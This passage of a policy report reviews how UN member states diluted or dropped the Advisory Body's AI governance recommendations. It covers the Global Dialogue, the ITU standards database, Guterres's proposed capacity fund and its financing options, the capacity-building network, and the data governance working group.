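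The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and wanted help from the UN more than supervision. It called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum and wanted the Dialogue to become its principal platform for AI, linking discussion to technical cooperation and finance. It would judge success by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure and technology. It also insisted that member states remain at the center and keep their "policy space", or freedom to set their own rules.

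The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) puts more weight on independent science, human rights and a strong role for non-governmental participants. It also calls for "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness" in response to recent frontier AI developments. This is close to the function the Advisory Body wanted, although the EU did not propose a system for it.

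### Is a forum for talking enough?

One objection is that the Dialogue is only talk. It cannot enforce anything, has little money and depends on two rivals, the United States and China. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the real difficulty is with the producers of frontier AI, because neither country seems willing to open its laboratories to international oversight. The article compares this with nuclear technology in 1953, when agreement between Washington and Moscow looked impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency was operating four years later, because both sides had decided they preferred seeing each other's activities to secrecy.

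The comparison supports creating an inspection agency, but it does not show that the Dialogue is failing at its own task. The Advisory Body had proposed a forum without powers, so states did not remove any enforcement powers from the proposal.

Supporters reply that the UN has legitimacy because it is the only forum where all countries can help shape global governance, a case set out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*. This is a real gain for the 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count. Several participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe thought Geneva was the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

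The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out, however, that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it difficult to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. The four areas of convergence are an example of such limited agreement. The defense is a convincing reason to have such a forum, but it gives little indication of whether governments will act differently because of it.

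The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test. It will take place about four months before the review of the Compact, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation expects in September. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as co-chairs. They can use the Panel's annual report and its thematic briefs, which it had started to publish by November 2026.

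Incident reporting would be a sensible priority area because it could remain voluntary, needs no inspectors, and has been requested by a leading AI company. Access to AI technology is a more likely choice, because most governments want it and EJIL: Talk! describes it as the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

The resolution provides for the Dialogue to meet every year, although it names venues only for 2026 and 2027. Some participants in the Brookings forum nevertheless believed that the Dialogue's mandate allows only one more meeting.

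Recommendation 2 counts as diluted. States created the forum and kept the exchange of good practice and the link to the Panel. But they halved the number of meetings, reduced the common understandings to a choice of priorities, and left out incident sharing, the function most useful for early warning.

### A database instead of a standards exchange

Recommendation 3 responded to the rapid growth of technical standards, which are agreed specifications for building, testing or managing AI systems. According to the Advisory Body, the main international standards bodies had adopted 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024. Yet these bodies had not agreed on definitions of terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. During the Advisory Body's consultations, businesses complained that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

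The proposed exchange would have brought together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and members of the Panel to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps, but not to write more standards. The Advisory Body thought safety standards could later become a basis for monitoring and verification if states ever created an AI agency.

In the Compact, states did not create the proposed standards exchange or assign a UN body to run one. In paragraph 58, they only "call on standards development organizations to collaborate" on interoperable standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights.

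In October 2024, at a summit in India, ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) proposed a shared database of AI standards. ITU presented the *AI Standards Exchange Database* on 11 July 2025, in partnership with the IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the AI Standards Hub, an existing information service. It now covers more than 870 standards and related publications, including drafts. That total is not comparable with the earlier count of 117, which covered only adopted standards from fewer organizations.

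ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes the database as a response to paragraphs 58 to 60 of the Compact and attributes the proposal for an "AI Standards Exchange" to them, but those paragraphs contain no such proposal. Paragraph 59 is about linguistic and cultural diversity and paragraph 60 is about partnerships for capacity-building, as ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* shows. The name and the idea match the Advisory Body's recommendation 3, so the Advisory Body may have influenced the standards bodies more than it influenced states on this point.

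The database does part of what the Advisory Body recommended. Users can search for standards by industry, by use and by the human activity that an AI system automates. The entries link to documents on other sites, and users have to buy some of these documents. ITU does not list a register of agreed definitions among the database's components, and it describes no process for judging the quality of standards or reporting gaps. But it expects the database to help standards bodies coordinate their work.

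The planned membership is also narrower. ITU said it would set up a committee of representatives from the contributing standards bodies to oversee the database. The plan gives no seats to companies, civil society or the Panel, all of which would have had seats in the exchange that the Advisory Body proposed.

The Advisory Body had suggested an AI standards summit with annual follow-up, and ITU, ISO and IEC held one in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. More than 300 participants from 65 countries attended, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The three organizations promised to pay more attention to the social effects of standards and their relationship with human rights, as ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) reports. This promise is relevant because the Advisory Body had criticized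 standard-setting for neglecting human rights, but it does not create a permanent forum for resolving differences.

Recommendation 3 therefore also counts as diluted. The function remains in the UN system, since ITU is a UN agency, but only as a database, without the proposed exchange. A regulator with few specialists can now find out which AI standards exist, but still has to work out whether two of them define "safety" the same way.

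## The fund, the capacity network and the data framework

The Advisory Body proposed a network of training centers (recommendation 4), a fund (recommendation 5) and common rules for training data (recommendation 6) to help governments that have no AI specialists, little compute and no data sets in their main languages. A list of standards or a yearly meeting does little for these governments. All three proposals depend on richer countries and companies sharing something they own. The fund, which relies on their money, has made the least progress.

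### From a fund to "financing options"

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted a fund with an independent governance structure that would accept money and in-kind help from public and private sources. It would pay for shared compute, data sets and testing tools, partly through the training centers. The aim was "to put a floor under the AI divide", a more modest goal than closing it, so that every country would have enough capacity to adapt models to local needs and take part in international work on AI.

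In paragraph 63 of the Compact, states asked the Secretary-General only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity. These had to take the idea of a fund into account and complement existing UN funding. Making the financing voluntary was a small change from the Advisory Body's proposal, which had not called for compulsory payments. Asking only for options was a larger change, since the General Assembly could choose none of them.

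UN Secretary-General Guterres responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN document A/79/966), in which he revived the proposed fund and estimated its cost.

### Who the money would be for

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" and matches each to the kinds of finance it can realistically attract.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely finance |
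|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Usually no AI strategy, few experts, unreliable power and internet | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own revenue |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Often a strategy, basic compute in universities or government, first pilot projects | Much the same as tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centers or computing clusters, some start-ups | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and private partners |
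| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in business and public services | A similar mix, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Capacity to train large general-purpose models | Mainly private investment and loans |

The fund would start with tier 0 countries and help some in tier 1. The report does not list the countries in each tier, but Guterres expects most eligible countries to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. The UN counts 92 members in these three groups.

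He argues that public money is needed because private investors will not invest in the bottom two tiers, where the likely returns are too low for the risk. Governments there also often lack a plan that an investor could support. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

The fund would pay for a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning basic skills, compute, data and models, together with a national strategy and international partners. With these, a government could try out AI in public services, write better-informed laws and contribute to talks on AI rules and standards. The contribution to talks connects the fund to the rest of the Advisory Body's plan, because a government gains less from joining the Dialogue if it cannot test the systems under discussion.

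Other donors have announced far larger sums. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched a €200 billion investment program. Guterres points out that several such announcements name no clear source of money and that many funds serve a single country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, ten of them least developed countries, might still get nothing. This gap in the announcements does not mean that donors have turned those countries down.

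### Raising the first billion

"Governing AI for Humanity" suggests an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. That is at least ten times the $100 million target in the first draft of the Compact. The suggestion came after states had stopped promising a fund.

It is still a small sum per country. If all 92 vulnerable states qualified and shared it equally, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million. An equal split is a fair approximation because Guterres expects the minimum capacity to be of similar size everywhere at first. The money would have to cover skills, data and compute for several years, so the report recommends that the least equipped countries have a small amount of local computing power, topped up with cloud services.

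Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. The most original of the other ideas is for large technology platforms to voluntarily donate perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", or one to five cents on a $100 purchase.

To raise $1 billion at the higher rate, the participating companies would need to handle $2 trillion of covered transactions ($1 billion divided by 0.0005). At the lower rate, they would need $10 trillion. For the full $3 billion, the range is $6 trillion to $30 trillion. The report doesn't define which transactions count or estimate how many there are, so readers can't tell from it whether these totals are achievable.

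Guterres writes that such small percentages would be "virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders". This is more convincing for customers than for shareholders. A platform keeps only part of each sale, so one that earned a 2% fee on each payment would give away between 0.5% and 2.5% of its fee income, while competitors outside the scheme paid nothing.

He cites as a model the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health initiative. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, raising the first $1 billion for AI would take more than seven years. The AI contribution would also be a donation, whereas governments require passengers to pay the airline charge.

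Several of the other options work only if someone has already agreed to pay:

- AI development bonds would copy the bonds that finance vaccines through Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. Donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors provide the cash at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, but the donors' pledges came first.
- In a debt swap, a creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the country invested the same amount in AI. The creditor loses the repayment, and the debtor still has to find the money in its own budget.
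- Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants, although the poorest countries are the ones that find it hardest to borrow.

Cryptocurrency exchanges could also donate a small share of their transactions. Gavi's experience shows that unusual financing can work on a large scale. But these ideas would only multiply or speed up contributions, and the fund has lacked a first contributor.

### Who would control the fund

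The Advisory Body had asked for the fund to have independent governance. Under Guterres's plan, a steering committee of donors, UN agencies and other stakeholders, including recipients' representatives, would guide its operational decisions. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say "without undue preponderance of commercial interests".

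So the experts would be independent, but the steering committee above them would not be, because it would include donors and UN agencies that may hope to carry out the projects. This arrangement is common in UN trust funds, and donors might refuse to pay without it. The report gives no formula for dividing the seats. In the same report, Guterres recommends the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, whose board includes donor and recipient governments, charities, companies, foundations and affected communities, and calls for "balanced representation" on a similar board for AI. The steering committee could meet that standard, but its description does not require it to.

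The transparency plan has a similar gap. The fund would publish contributions and decisions, but its financial reports would give only overall spending, so outsiders might not learn what a particular project cost.

He also moved some of the fund's work elsewhere. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to pool in-kind contributions with money. But in the report, a separate service would match offers of compute credits, training or data to countries that request them, and a coordination platform would help funders avoid paying for the same thing twice. Both could operate without a fund, which makes them easier for reluctant states to accept, but neither would give a tier 0 country any money.

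### Two years without a decision

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, passed eight weeks after the report was published, creates no fund and does not mention the report. It lists capacity gaps among the Dialogue's topics, with a view to using existing mechanisms, and encourages contributions only for the Panel and the Dialogue, including travel for participants from developing countries. The session at which states were supposed to consider Guterres's options ended in September 2025.

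Guterres then took the request to a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all*, 2026), where he asked for the top of his earlier range. "Our target is $3 billion," he said, in remarks published by the United Nations in India, and he described this as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The comparison shows that the money exists, but it does not give any particular company a reason to contribute.

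Guterres was still asking for the fund nine months later, on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. The UN's news service described the fund as something that he "has proposed", in a report carried as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Assembly had evidently not created it, and no public pledge to it is known as of early December 2026. The fund will lose its main advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of the month.

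Developing countries have made clear that they want money. The Group of 77 and China asked for the Dialogue to lead to finance and technical cooperation, and participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly pay for regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. The summit's final call urged the same groups to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This is weaker than a commitment to a particular fund.

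Donors' views are harder to establish. Guterres's office consulted potential contributors for the 2025 report, but the report attributes no offers to them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needs to spread faster, especially in the global South. A company can act on that by selling or donating its own services, without giving money to a fund that others control. The United States promotes exports of American AI and rejects a larger UN role in governing the technology, so it is unlikely to be an early donor.

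Recommendation 5, the fund, counts as dropped because states asked for options in paragraph 63 but have taken none of them up, so no part of the fund's function survives. One could argue that states only diluted the proposal, since the paragraph does mention the fund. The Assembly could still revive it, and the design is ready if a donor appears.

### A network that grew from an invitation

Recommendation 4 had a better result, although states gave it little more written support. The Advisory Body wanted to link UN-affiliated training centers that would teach officials how to govern AI and give researchers and entrepreneurs access to trainers, compute and data that they could not find in their own countries.

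In paragraphs 60 to 62, the Compact relies on partnerships and existing mechanisms instead of setting up a capacity network. In paragraph 9 of the 2025 resolution, states encouraged UN bodies to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity, "within their respective mandates and resources". That leaves capacity building with organizations that were already doing it, such as ITU, which runs an AI Skills Coalition with 50 partners, and UNESCO, which trains public servants.

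The network came from a single paragraph near the end of Guterres's financing report, where he invited states to consider creating "centres for exchange and cooperation" and offering them to a network that the UN would support. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* reports that the two countries took up the invitation and promoted the idea at an event during the General Assembly. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, the network included fourteen countries by the New Delhi summit: six in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa), five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam), and Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and Slovakia.

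The capacity network opened formally in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the first Dialogue, as the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports members from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. China's deputy representative in Geneva, Shen Jian, welcomed the network as a milestone. China has an obvious interest in a network that serves the global South, belongs to the UN system and did not have the United States among its first fourteen countries.

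The network is close to what the Advisory Body had in mind, and it shows that governments can build something useful without waiting for a resolution. Its weakness is that it has no fund and relies on what its members and partners choose to offer. Only four of the fourteen countries (Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal) are on the UN's list of least developed countries, so most tier 0 countries would depend on centers abroad. The request in Bridgetown for shared chips, four months after the launch, suggests that access to compute remained a problem.

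The United Nations University has launched a second network with a similar purpose, the *UNU Global AI Network*, which brings together universities, companies, governments and civil society groups. The university says the network is meant to put the Compact into practice. The network is mainly a platform for cooperation, whereas the Advisory Body wanted centers with equipment and data to share.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has developed a guided online tool for writing national AI strategies, which many of the poorest countries lack. It scheduled the launch for 21 September 2026, with Lesotho as the first country to use the tool, according to its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. The tool is supposed to produce a costed plan, for which Lesotho will then need a funder.

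The Panel also released a brief on capacity-building the day before the Bridgetown summit. In it, according to allAfrica, the Panel notes that testing AI systems in a country's own languages is valuable because it can reveal where they fail or become unsafe. Such tests need local speakers and evaluators more than huge data centers, so they would suit a network of modest training centers well.

Recommendation 4 counts as diluted. A network exists under UN auspices, but the General Assembly did not establish it, and it has no guaranteed funding for the compute and data that the Advisory Body wanted it to provide.

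### Training data inside a wider debate

In recommendation 6, the Advisory Body proposed a framework specifically for AI training data. It would set common definitions and principles, as well as standards for recording where the data comes from and how developers use it. It would also promote ways to share data fairly, such as data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people who provide it. The Advisory Body suggested that a legal body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law could start work on the framework.

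States chose a different commission and a broader subject. In paragraph 48 of the Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*, they asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". The group may recommend basic principles, ways to make national data systems compatible and to share the benefits of data, and options for safe flows of data across borders. The list doesn't mention AI training data, but nothing excludes it.

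The group has 27 state members and 27 from business, civil society, universities and the technical community. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* reports that at the first meeting, in May 2025, members discarded the draft terms of reference and started again. The United States argued that data governance belongs at the national level and that the group should share information and build capacity without drawing up universal principles. This position conflicted with the Advisory Body's aim of establishing common principles.

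The members agreed on their terms in July 2025. They work by consensus, but when they cannot agree, the chair describes the different views in a note. The United States had wanted to require everyone's approval even for summaries of dissent. Under the final rule, a single government can keep a principle from becoming a consensus recommendation, but the report will still include the disagreement.

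Digital Watch reports that the original plan ended with a sixth meeting in April 2026. That meeting moved to June, when members were due to discuss a first draft of their report, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. The organizers then scheduled two more meetings. The last, on 4 and 5 November, was still for preparing the report, according to UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. By then the group had produced only drafts and background papers, but it is not late, because its deadline is the Assembly's eighty-first session, which runs until September 2027.

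One sentence of the draft, quoted by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, says that AI systems depend on the quality, provenance, transparency and accountability of data, and calls for coordinated governance of AI and data. The partnership wants the group to go much further, with common expectations for recording the origin of training data, clearer licensing for creators, and minimum standards for the workers who label data.

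The partnership's best argument for treating training data separately is that it may be hard to delete. When someone includes personal data in a question to an AI system, the company can delete the data afterwards. But a model trained on the same data may retain some of it and pass it on to later versions, where it is difficult or impossible to remove. A general rule that people can withdraw their data may therefore not work after training. The partnership also accepts that many general principles apply to AI, and it warns that uniform rules on data flows could deepen inequality between countries. A good general framework would therefore cover some of what AI requires, but not training.

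Sharing the benefits is difficult for a related reason. After a developer has combined thousands of data sets, it is hard to work out how much any one contributed to the finished product, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Contribution by ODET to the CSTD 2026-2027 priority theme* (2026). One South African project avoids this calculation by giving African researchers free use of its speech data and charging others an access fee, which goes into creating more local data. The office also recommends exploring "data fiduciaries", neutral intermediaries between data providers and users, an idea very close to the Advisory Body's data trusts. These are one UN office's suggestions to the commission, and the working group does not have to adopt them.

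Recommendation 6 barely counts as diluted. A UN group is working on principles for all kinds of data that could apply to training data, but no UN body is specifically assigned to set standards for training data. Developers still train models under whatever national rules apply to them.
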